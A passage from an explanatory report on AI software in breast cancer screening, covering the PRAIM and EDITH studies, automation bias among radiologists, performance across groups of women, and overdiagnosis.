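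The two groups may still have differed in the examinations that had no "normal" tag. The software scored 3.7% of these high enough for an alert in the software group and 3.3% in the control group. It scored both groups in the same way, so the software group may have had slightly more cancer to find. Weighting by radiologist could have corrected for this if the difference came from the sites where the radiologists worked.

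Eisemann and colleagues checked the method in several ways. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of groups gave a 19.0% rise in detection and a 1.5% fall in recall. They also ran the analysis on an invented intervention that should have had no effect, and found a 0.8% difference in detection. This small difference is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a fairly large bias.

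The alerts provide evidence that does not depend on the weighting. They led to the detection of 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group, which is close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. The other reader would probably have caught some of these cancers, but the evidence for a real gain in detection is still much stronger than the evidence for a fall in recalls.

Some of the authors worked for Vara, which monitored the software's output during the study. Vara also updated the product ten times and its underlying models three times, without using study data to train them. PRAIM's results therefore apply to a changing product, as a programme would use it, rather than to any single version. Eisemann and colleagues have published the anonymised data and the analysis code, so others can check the adjustment.

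### EDITH, a trial of two workflows

The UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare replacement and sorting with standard double reading. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres and a planned start in May 2026. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that recruitment began in November at Cambridge University Hospitals. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) also reported in early December that the NHS had started recruiting.

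Each centre will run all three arms, and chance will decide which arm applies to each clinic day:

- In the control arm, two people read every examination.
- In the replacement arm, one person reads first and the software then looks for cancers that the person missed.
- In the sorting arm, the software scores the examination first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the result. A very high score always leads to arbitration.

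In both software arms, disagreements about recall go to arbitration as usual. Four companies are taking part, and each centre will use one product, also chosen at random. Each centre starts with a short set-up phase in which two people read every examination and may also consider the software's result. This lets staff check the installation and get used to the output, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

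Random assignment by clinic day removes PRAIM's main weakness, because radiologists cannot move difficult examinations from one arm to another. Each centre also provides its own control group, so a centre that recalls many women does so in all three arms. However, if the same people read for every arm, what they learn from the software may change how they read without it, which would make the arms look more alike.

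EDITH is also the first of these trials to test replacement and sorting at the same centres. ScreenTrustCAD tested replacement and MASAI tested sorting, in different parts of Sweden and with different products, so their results can't show which workflow is better. The registered plan is to compare each software arm of EDITH with double reading, not with the other software arm, but the two arms' results should still be far easier to compare than those of the Swedish trials.

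Women whose mammograms the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, will have two human readers but stay in their assigned arm for the analysis. This slightly dilutes the software's measured effect but gives the NHS a realistic estimate of what the workflow would achieve among everyone who attends.

### What EDITH would have to find

EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The team treats a difference of at least 1 cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, a figure taken from MASAI's early results. A software arm passes on recall if it leads to no more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000. This is far stricter than the margin in Kelly and colleagues' study, which would have allowed 49 extra false alarms per 1,000.

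Both targets are harder to meet than they look. With 220,000 women in each arm and England's detection rate of 9 per 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection would be about ±0.6 per 1,000. With a recall rate of 4%, the interval for the difference in recall would be about ±1.2 per 1,000. These estimates ignore the grouping of women by clinic day, which would widen both intervals somewhat.

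To rule out an increase of more than 2 recalls per 1,000, an arm would therefore have to show an increase of no more than about 0.8 per 1,000. The margin applies to all recalls, including those of women with cancer, so an arm that found one more cancer per 1,000 would need fewer false recalls to pass.

The registry also defines EDITH's detection hypothesis unusually. Read literally, it requires the trial to show a difference of at least 1 per 1,000, not just one above zero. That would take an observed difference of about 1.6 per 1,000. MASAI ended with 1.4 more cancers and 1.5 more recalls per 1,000, so the same differences in EDITH would miss both targets. The wording may only describe the effect size that the team designed the trial to detect, in which case 660,000 women are easily enough.

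EDITH's main analysis will come before its interval cancers can be counted. Recruitment should end in November 2028 and the final analysis needs about three years of follow-up, so full results are unlikely before the end of 2031. At about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of roughly 15%. A 12% fall, as in MASAI, would be slightly too small to detect reliably, but EDITH should show whether either workflow prevents substantially more interval cancers than double reading.

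EDITH should also help programmes choose a product. Only seven or eight of the 30 centres will use each of the four products, and the centres' patients and machines may differ. The team will therefore run all four products on the same stored mammograms towards the end of the trial to find out which works best with each manufacturer's machines. This comparison will measure only accuracy, since nobody will act on the scores.

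The UK government, in *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, predicted that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists, but it could free up only part of their time. Replacing one reader in all of England's 2.15 million examinations would save about 43,000 hours a year, at the 50 examinations an hour that the MASAI team assumed. That equals about 25 people reading full time, before counting any extra arbitration. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

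## How radiologists respond to AI, and who decides on recall

None of the trials described so far let software recall a woman on its own. Radiologists review its output and decide, so the number of extra cancers a programme finds depends on which suggestions they accept. They may dismiss a correct warning or follow the software when it is wrong, an error known as automation bias. Experienced readers seem quite willing to overrule the software when it flags something, but less careful when it flags nothing.

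### What happened to PRAIM's alerts

Eisemann and colleagues counted what happened to PRAIM's alerts at each step among the 260,739 women in the software group.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
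| Tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

These recalls found cancer more often than those in the software group as a whole, where 14.5% of recalled women had cancer. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 (30%) were DCIS, compared with 20% DCIS in the whole group. Overdiagnosis may therefore account for some of the gain.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study does not report how many of those women had cancer. Some rejections will have spared healthy women a recall, but in other cases radiologists may have missed a tumour that the software had marked. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

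### Fast reading or careless reading

Radiologists using the software took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds for one without a tag and 99 seconds for one that scored high enough for an alert. Spending less time on the tagged examinations could be efficient, since almost all the cancers were in the untagged ones, but it could also mean that the tag made radiologists look less carefully.

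The reading times alone are not enough to settle this, because tagged examinations are easier and would be quicker to read anyway, and the team could not measure reading times in the control group. The viewer also offered a list of only the tagged examinations, to be read one after another, which encouraged faster reading.

Radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 tagged women in the software group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the control group, where nobody used the viewer. If they had simply trusted the tag, they should have recalled fewer women in the software group. They also found fewer cancers among the women recalled in that group, so there were 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with 46 in the control group.

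The comparison is rough because it includes only 45 cancers and often only one of the two readers had seen the tag. Radiologists who preferred the viewer may also have recalled more women in general. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag could reduce false recalls by making radiologists less inclined to recall women, but there is no sign of that in these unadjusted counts.

### Who raised the flag in Stockholm

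The ScreenTrustCAD researchers, who used a program made by Lunit, compared the decisions of the consensus discussion according to who or what had flagged the examination. The counts below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The last column is calculated from those counts.

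| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | about 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| One radiologist and the software | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | about 61 (25%) | 97 |

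When all three flagged an examination, the discussion recalled 82.6% of the women.

The gap between 22% and 3.4% arises partly because the software's flags were filtered more strictly, so it does not mean that the software reads mammograms six times as well as a radiologist. At discussion, 95% of the cases flagged only by the software were dismissed, compared with 86% of those flagged only by a radiologist. Stricter filtering leaves fewer but more convincing cases, which raises the percentage with cancer. Before filtering, the gap was much smaller, at 10 cancers per 1,000 flags for the software and 5 for a radiologist, though both rates exclude any cancers among the women dismissed at discussion.

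The first two rows also include only disagreements. Most cancers that a radiologist spotted were flagged by a colleague or the software too, so they appear in other rows. A radiologist's lone flags are cases that a colleague and the software had both marked normal, and they are a poor measure of how well that radiologist reads overall.

When two radiologists had flagged a mammogram, 57% of the women were recalled after the consensus discussion, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When one radiologist and the software had flagged it instead, 39% were recalled, and 25% of those had cancer. Karin Dembrower, who led the study, concludes that radiologists rely less on the software than on a colleague, which may reduce its benefit. The study also allows for a simpler explanation, that the software flags subtler signs, which are harder for a panel to confirm.

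The programme could not have solved this by recalling every woman flagged only by the software, because that would have added 1,800 recalls, or 33 per 1,000 women, and more than doubled the recall rate.

### When panels overrule the software

Kelly and colleagues had to assume what arbitrators would do if Google's software replaced the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 NHS readers make those decisions in a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The researchers used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London services. They kept the first reader's original verdict and took the second from either the original second reader or the software.

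Pairs of readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the human workflow and 5,283 from the software workflow. They could see the boxes the software had drawn, but not its scores.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | One person and software, before | One person and software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers flagged | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
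| Cancers found at the next screen flagged | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the software workflow flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that would be diagnosed later, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. The final detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, the gain had been at least 1.5 per 1,000. Replacement still saved an estimated 40% of reading time, so its benefit in this study was a lighter workload rather than earlier diagnosis.

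The panels dismissed correct software flags for 93 women with cancer. Of these cancers, 52 had been found at the next screen, 28 between screens and 13 at the original screen. But the panels also rightly dismissed 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms. Recalling all the women whose flags they dismissed would have produced a positive predictive value of about 4%, half the NHS minimum for a first screen. The panels' scepticism was therefore reasonable, even though some women missed an early diagnosis.

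If the same ratio, one in 26, applied to the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected in PRAIM, roughly 45 of them would have had cancer. The true number could be higher, because PRAIM's alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, or lower, because German women return for screening a year sooner.

Many of the software's correct flags were unconvincing because it marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew where the tumour was in 84 of the 93 women. The software marked it correctly in 44 of the 84, but in 20 of those 44 it also marked something harmless. In 36 women it missed the tumour and marked only other places. In the remaining four, who had more than one cancer, it marked one and missed another.

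Earlier mammograms also gave panels a reason to discount the software's findings. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrations in the software workflow. A panel may dismiss a finding that has not changed in three years, and it knows that the software did not use the earlier images. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the software was unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications. Warren and colleagues suggest having the software use earlier images, showing a confidence value for each box and telling readers which flagged women turned out to have cancer. They also raise the possibility of sending women with very high scores straight to recall.

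A programme can instead change the panel's instructions. In Scotland's GEMINI study, two or three senior readers reviewed examinations that only the software had flagged. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, they were told to recall women for subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones. These instructions may have helped the software find its 11 extra cancers, but GEMINI did not compare different instructions.

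A French experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether readers treat software differently from a colleague. Four radiologists, acting as second readers, saw a first reader's marks, which came from either software or another radiologist. The researchers randomised both the source of the marks and whether the second reader was told what it was. The cases came from 220 women, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

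After adjusting for the accuracy of the first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the software had read first, mainly because second readers removed more of its false alarms. Knowing whether the software had read first raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the radiologists also dismissed 13 correct marks, all from the software. Final accuracy was lower with the software as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than the second readers removed.

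Software can also help a panel decide which recalls to drop. Kerschke and colleagues tested this on 2,257 women whom a German programme had recalled. Dropping every finding that Transpara did not score would have spared about 600 women a false alarm, but missed 17 of the 295 cancers that the panel had recalled. Twelve of the 17 appeared as calcifications. For masses, sensitivity fell only from 98.5% to 97.1%. The study applied a fixed rule to past cases, so it does not show what a panel would do if it saw the scores.

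### Following the software when it is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject, in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms using suggestions from a fake AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

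| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary recall or biopsy.

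The size of the effect does not carry over to screening. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out, 12 errors in 40 is a high rate and the system was simulated. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the readers. Some wrong categories, such as a 1 instead of a 2, would not change what happens to the woman.

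A later experiment used a real product and recorded where readers looked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience assess 60 mammograms without software, then again six weeks later with Lunit's program. The team chose the cases so that the program missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

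On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also moved their eyes around the image slightly less, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That is a small change for such a large drop in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at some of the tumours but dismissed them because the program had not marked them.

The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers' specificity in those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%, even though the program had marked healthy tissue. The marks came with suspicion scores, and a low score may be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the marks scored only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the program, compared with two with it.

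Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study used one company's product and that the readers had little experience with such software. Almost a quarter of the cases were cancers that the program had missed, a far higher proportion than in screening.

As a rough estimate for the invented cohort, software that missed 9% of the 60 screen-detected cancers, as Google's did in Britain, would miss about five. Automation bias would cause a reader affected as strongly as Taib and colleagues' readers to miss two or three of them. The 29% rise in detection in MASAI would add 17 cancers. Detection figures from trials such as MASAI already include the effect of any automation bias, so the bias probably reduces the benefit of software without cancelling it.

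Another eye-tracking study suggests that AI can both help and harm by changing where radiologists look. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes how 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With the software, they were more accurate and spent more time looking at the tumours. But AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast, where any cancer the software had not marked would be.

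### Before or after the human reading

One possible safeguard is to hide the software's result until the radiologist has made a decision. PRAIM hid its alerts in this way, and South Korea's AI-STREAM hid all of the software's output. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score first but had to read the images before turning on the software's marks.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations without software, then with it, and finally with both the software and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced its result. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the software's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category.

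| | Wrong advice shown first | Wrong advice shown after an initial reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Software with heatmaps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The figures refer to cases in which wrong advice swayed the radiologist. Reading the images before seeing the advice gave hardly any protection, because radiologists often abandoned a correct first answer. They were misled half as often with heatmaps, but they used these in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment had only six readers, half the cases were malignant and many errors were planted, so it cannot show how often wrong advice sways radiologists in screening.

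Which verdicts the software can change matters as much as when its result appears. PRAIM's alerts could only prompt a radiologist to reconsider a normal verdict, so a wrong alert could cause a false recall but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they had already seen. A recommendation that can change the verdict in either direction, like the one in Milan, carries both risks.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's marks may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection on CT scans, found that showing the marks after the first reading added 78 seconds per case, while showing them from the start saved 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a CT scan has far more images than a mammogram.

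### The examinations left for people

Software that sorts or removes examinations changes how often radiologists see cancer. If PRAIM's radiologists had read only the untagged examinations, the rate of screen-detected cancer in their list would have risen from 6 to 14 per 1,000. In the first part of MASAI, two people read each examination in the highest-scoring tenth of the software's scale, where 72 per 1,000 women had a screen-detected cancer. Most of the other examinations had a single reader, including a large group in which the rate was only 0.2 per 1,000.

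People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. The Harvard professor Jeremy Wolfe, in comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), warns that this applies to cancer, but notes that removing even half of all examinations would only double the frequency of cancer among those that remain. If the effect holds when AI sorts screening examinations, radiologists should do better on the high-scoring ones and worse on the low-scoring ones, which have no second reader to catch a mistake.

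*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives an idea of how strongly the proportion of cancers in a set of examinations can affect radiologists' decisions. It compared the original screening decisions on 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, with those of radiologists who read the same examinations in a study.

| | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
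|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 34% | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists without software | 59% | 84% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with software | 46% | 78% | 85% |

Radiologists flagged far more of the same examinations when cancer was common in the set. Software calibrated for ordinary screening partly reversed this increase. It may therefore help keep readers consistent when the proportion of cancers changes, though here it reduced correct flags as well as false alarms. The results also show why sensitivity and specificity measured on a set enriched with cancers can differ so much from those in a clinic.

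### Keeping and learning the skill

If software does more of the reading, radiologists may gradually become worse at reading without it, a process called deskilling. The evidence for this in mammography is still indirect, because these experiments followed readers for only weeks or months.

The risk depends on the workflow. In the part of MASAI covered by the safety check, having two radiologists read every examination would have required about 80,000 readings, 488 of them of women with screen-detected cancer. With the software sorting examinations, radiologists made about 43,000 readings, 452 of them of women with screen-detected cancer. They kept almost all their exposure to cancer but lost nearly half their practice with normal breasts. However, they saw many of those tumours with the software's marks available, which is different practice from finding them unaided.

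Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of human readings, for both cancers and normal examinations. England's 4.3 million readings a year are enough for about 1,075 people to meet the NHS minimum of 4,000 each. Half that total would be enough for about 540, so the service would have to give the work to fewer readers or lower the minimum.

Trainees are less able to check the software's output against their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed an assessment after seeing that output. Some changed the category because they noticed a finding they had missed, and others because they trusted the software more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the software, so they may have become more or less certain without seeing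 anything new.

Residents can also read images correctly and still follow bad advice about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents received some wrong risk estimates. They changed their management plan to follow the error in 19.4% of the cases they had placed in the correct BI-RADS category. A test of categorization alone would miss this mistake.

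Pesapane recommends that radiologists record their own impression before seeing the software's output, learn its common failures and study cases in which their reading differed from its result. Dratsch, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, suggests showing how probable each result is, explaining how the system produces its results and making readers feel accountable for their decisions. These proposals are sensible, but most remain untested in screening. Heatmaps have some experimental support, and Sossavi and colleagues' results support telling readers when a mark comes from software.

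### Whether every image needs a reader

Radiologists catch some cancers that software misses. In PRAIM's software group, they found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged normal. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers found 39% of the cancers the program had left unmarked.

Human readers are an imperfect safeguard against software faults. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good results may overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine. Readers are there partly to notice such changes, but long experience of reliable results makes it harder to stay alert.

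The strongest argument against reading examinations with very low scores is the time it takes. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per examination, even a single reader would spend at least 63 hours on tagged examinations for each cancer found. The 2,233 examinations with an alert took far less time, about 18 minutes per cancer at the median of 99 seconds, or 36 minutes if the average was twice the median. Vara, the company behind PRAIM's software, now has European certification to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

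A programme short of radiologists would therefore find more cancers if they spent less time on the examinations the software scores lowest and more on those it flags. A programme with enough staff has good reason to keep one reader for the low-scoring examinations, provided that person reads them properly. Hiding the "normal" tag and mixing those examinations with the others would remove the cue to read them quickly, but would also lose some of the time the tag saves.

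## Which women and which cancers are affected

No study has yet shown that classifiers are clearly worse than radiologists for a particular group of women, but most groups contain too few cancers to tell. It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers found with software would ever have caused harm.

### Why small groups are hard to judge

Suppose a tenth of the women in the invented cohort belong to a minority group and have 8 of the 80 cancers. If the programme finds 4 of those 8 and 56 of the other 72, its sensitivity is still 75% overall, but 50% in the minority group and 78% in everyone else.

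Eight cancers are too few to show that such a gap is real. The 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity p, measured on n cancers, is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If sensitivity is 50%, the margin of error is 35 percentage points either way with 8 cancers in the sample and 10 points with 100. Specificity is much easier to measure precisely because every woman without cancer counts towards it.

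Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They put this at 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their study's rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. Their estimate is also suited to a sensitivity near 90%. At the 54% they measured with 39 months of follow-up, the same precision would take about 380 cancers.

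### First screens, age and breast density

In the NHS study of Google's system, the software performed best relative to human readers at women's first screens. The figures for later screens are calculated from the overall rates.

| Share of women flagged | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.1% | about 6.4% |
| First reader | 11.8% | about 4.5% |
| Final decision | 8.5% | about 3.3% |

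The rate at which the software flags women hardly changes between first and later screens, because only the readers can use earlier mammograms. At first screens, the software flagged slightly more women with cancer than the first reader (10.0 against 9.2 per 1,000), though that difference could be due to chance. But first screens made up only 14% of the sample, and at later screens the software flagged nearly twice as many women as the services recalled.

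In Germany's PRAIM study, detection rose by similar amounts at first screens (19%) and later ones (18%), and recall hardly changed at either. Eisemann and colleagues also give results by age and breast density. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do.

| Group in PRAIM | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with software | Change in detection (95% interval) | Change in recall (95% interval) |
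|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–59 | 5.1 and 5.7 | +12% (−4 to 31) | −5% (−10 to 0) |
| Aged 60–69 | 6.5 and 7.9 | +23% (6 to 42) | +4% (−4 to 12) |
| Non-dense breasts | 5.4 and 6.3 | +17% (2 to 33) | −3% (−8 to 3) |
| Dense breasts | 6.2 and 7.4 | +19% (−1 to 41) | −4% (−10 to 3) |

In several studies, the software appeared to flag older women more readily, whether or not they had cancer. In the NHS study, its advantage in sensitivity was greatest in women over 65. Its specificity was better than the first reader's at ages 50 to 54, but many of those women were at their first screen, so age and first-screen status may not be separate effects. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues found more false positives with the software than without it among women aged 60 and over. These differences are small, but a programme that extends screening to women in their seventies should check its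 false positives by age.

MASAI provides the best evidence for women in their forties, because 38% of its participants were under 50, while PRAIM and the NHS study started at 50. In MASAI, sensitivity rose by a similar amount with the software across ages and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with the software and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The 71.1% is still well below the 80.5% for all women screened with the software.

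### Ethnicity and deprivation

Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities by ethnicity or deprivation. Two small groups failed the five-point margin for sensitivity, but neither result is good evidence of bias:

- In the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods (2,192 women), the software was 7 points more sensitive than the first reader. The group failed because the confidence interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better.
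- Among women of mixed ethnicity (1,132 women), the software was 4.8 points less sensitive. The group had 21 cancers, so the whole difference amounts to one cancer.

The same uncertainty means that a small group may have a gap even if none is visible. NHS services also record ethnicity inconsistently, and the study under-represents women who attend irregularly, in some cases perhaps because of poverty. MASAI has no data on ethnicity, so it cannot supply the missing evidence on that point.

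American data include larger minority groups. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model for Breast Cancer* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit's tomosynthesis software on 163,449 examinations from the EMBED collection. Lunit helped fund the study and employed three of the researchers. Only 4% of patients in the software's training data were Black, while 46% of the test examinations were of Black patients.

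At its commercial threshold, the software flagged 71% of the 653 cancers in Black women and 77% of the 619 in White women. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 1 to 11 percentage points for that gap, so it may well be real. Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that performance was robust across race, and the AUC was similar, at 0.91 for Black women and 0.92 for White women. But AUC averages over every threshold, so it can be similar for two groups even when the share of cancers flagged at a particular threshold differs.

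The gap may reflect differences in tumour type or breast density, because the study examined each characteristic separately. In an earlier experiment, *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography*, Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2023) also used EMBED to train a network to tell abnormal patches of tissue from normal ones. Nearly all the characteristics they examined seemed to affect its accuracy when taken one at a time, but most of the differences disappeared when they analysed the characteristics together. Density still mattered, with false alarms 1.9 times as likely in the second-densest category as in the least dense, and 2.5 times as likely in the densest.

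Even large datasets contain few cancers from the smallest groups of women. In the EMBED data that Kundu and colleagues used, only 19 positive images came from American Indian or Alaska Native women and 14 from women of more than one race. The effect of breast density also differed between the two models they tested. Sensitivity was higher in the densest breasts than in the least dense for the model tested on EMBED, but fell with density for the one tested on RSNA. The two models learned from different labels, so a programme cannot assume that a gap between groups of women in one product will appear in another.

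### Types of cancer the software misses

In Brown-Mulry and colleagues' study, the type of lesion made more difference than age or race.

| Cancers | Number | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 914 | 83% |
| Non-invasive | 454 | 55% |
| With a mass | 236 | 85% |
| With architectural distortion | 214 | 83% |
| With asymmetry | 538 | 78% |
| With calcifications | 627 | 66% |

Non-invasive cancer often shows only as calcifications, so these two weaknesses probably overlap. Tomosynthesis can show tiny calcifications less clearly than an ordinary mammogram, so the images may be part of the problem.

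Zhang and colleagues' network missed architectural distortion, in which tissue looks pulled out of shape without a visible mass, slightly more often than other findings. Lunit's product flagged most cancers with distortion, but it also flagged 19% of the examinations in which distortion turned out not to be cancer.

These percentages cover only cancers that radiologists had found. Brown-Mulry and colleagues counted 105 interval cancers separately, and the software flagged 33 of them. Three quarters of the interval cancers were in dense breasts, compared with 46% of the screen-detected ones. The percentages therefore overstate how well the software detects cancer in dense breasts.

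### Women the software cannot assess

Google's system does not assess women with breast implants, or examinations with missing views or more than the standard four images. Radiographers take extra images when a breast is too large to fit on one, so the four-image limit probably excludes many women with large breasts. For these and other reasons, Kelly and colleagues left 7% of women out of their main analysis. When they ran the software silently at London sites, they left out 15% (1,612 of 10,878).

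If these women keep two human readers, they are no worse off than before, but they do not share in any improvement in detection.

Other products can handle more examinations. MASAI included women with implants, who had additional views with the implant pushed aside, and Transpara scored all but 0.7% of examinations in the software group. The trial also included 2,173 women with a history of breast cancer. Among these women, screening found ten cancers in the software group and eight in the control group, too few for a useful comparison.

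### Which extra cancers are found

PRAIM and MASAI both found more cancers with software, but the mix of cancer types differed between the two studies. The table gives the change in detection for each type, with 95% intervals. Grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest.

| Type | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| DCIS | +68% (30 to 117) | +48% (1 to 118) |
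| All invasive | +8% (−4 to 21) | +24% (4 to 48) |
| Invasive, grade 1 | +30% (1 to 68) | +49% (9 to 103) |
| Invasive, grade 2 | +10% (−6 to 28) | +8% (−16 to 39) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | −29% (−48 to −1) | +20% (−26 to 97) |
| Invasive, over 20 mm or more advanced | −9% (−29 to 17) | −9% (−39 to 38) |

The rise in invasive cancer in PRAIM, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance. The fall in grade 3 cancers may be less worrying than it looks, because the grade was missing for 66 invasive cancers in the software group and 18 in the control group, which could explain part of the fall.

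The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Their intervals for invasive cancer overlap between 4% and 21%, so a true increase of 10% would fit both. In both studies, the clearest increases were in DCIS and grade 1 invasive cancer, the types most likely to grow slowly or not at all.

Software raises DCIS detection in practice, even though it missed nearly half of the non-invasive cancers in the American data when working alone. PRAIM's radiologists still read every examination, so they could find the DCIS that the software missed, and any that only the software detected added to the number found.

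### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that nobody would have diagnosed in the woman's lifetime without screening. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy result is correct. The woman then has treatment that cannot help her. For DCIS, the treatment is usually surgery, followed by radiotherapy or hormone treatment, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*.

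A higher detection rate is not in itself a benefit, because it gives equal weight to cancers that would have killed the woman and cancers that would not.

Doctors cannot tell which women they have overdiagnosed, because they treat DCIS when they find it and never see what it would have done. Researchers have to compare populations:

overdiagnosed share = (number diagnosed with screening − number diagnosed without it) ÷ number diagnosed with screening

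Both counts must continue for many years. Otherwise, cancers that screening merely found early will look overdiagnosed.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis ranging from about 10% to more than 50%. A study of more than 57,000 women in the NHS programme, reported in Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, gave a lower estimate of 3.7% of screen-detected cancers.

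In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition in population-based screening*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) simulated Dutch women who attend screening every two years. They estimated that 20% of DCIS was overdiagnosed, but the estimate ranged from 18% to 94% depending on the definition of overdiagnosis. They also cite five American models that shared one definition and gave estimates from 34% to 72%.

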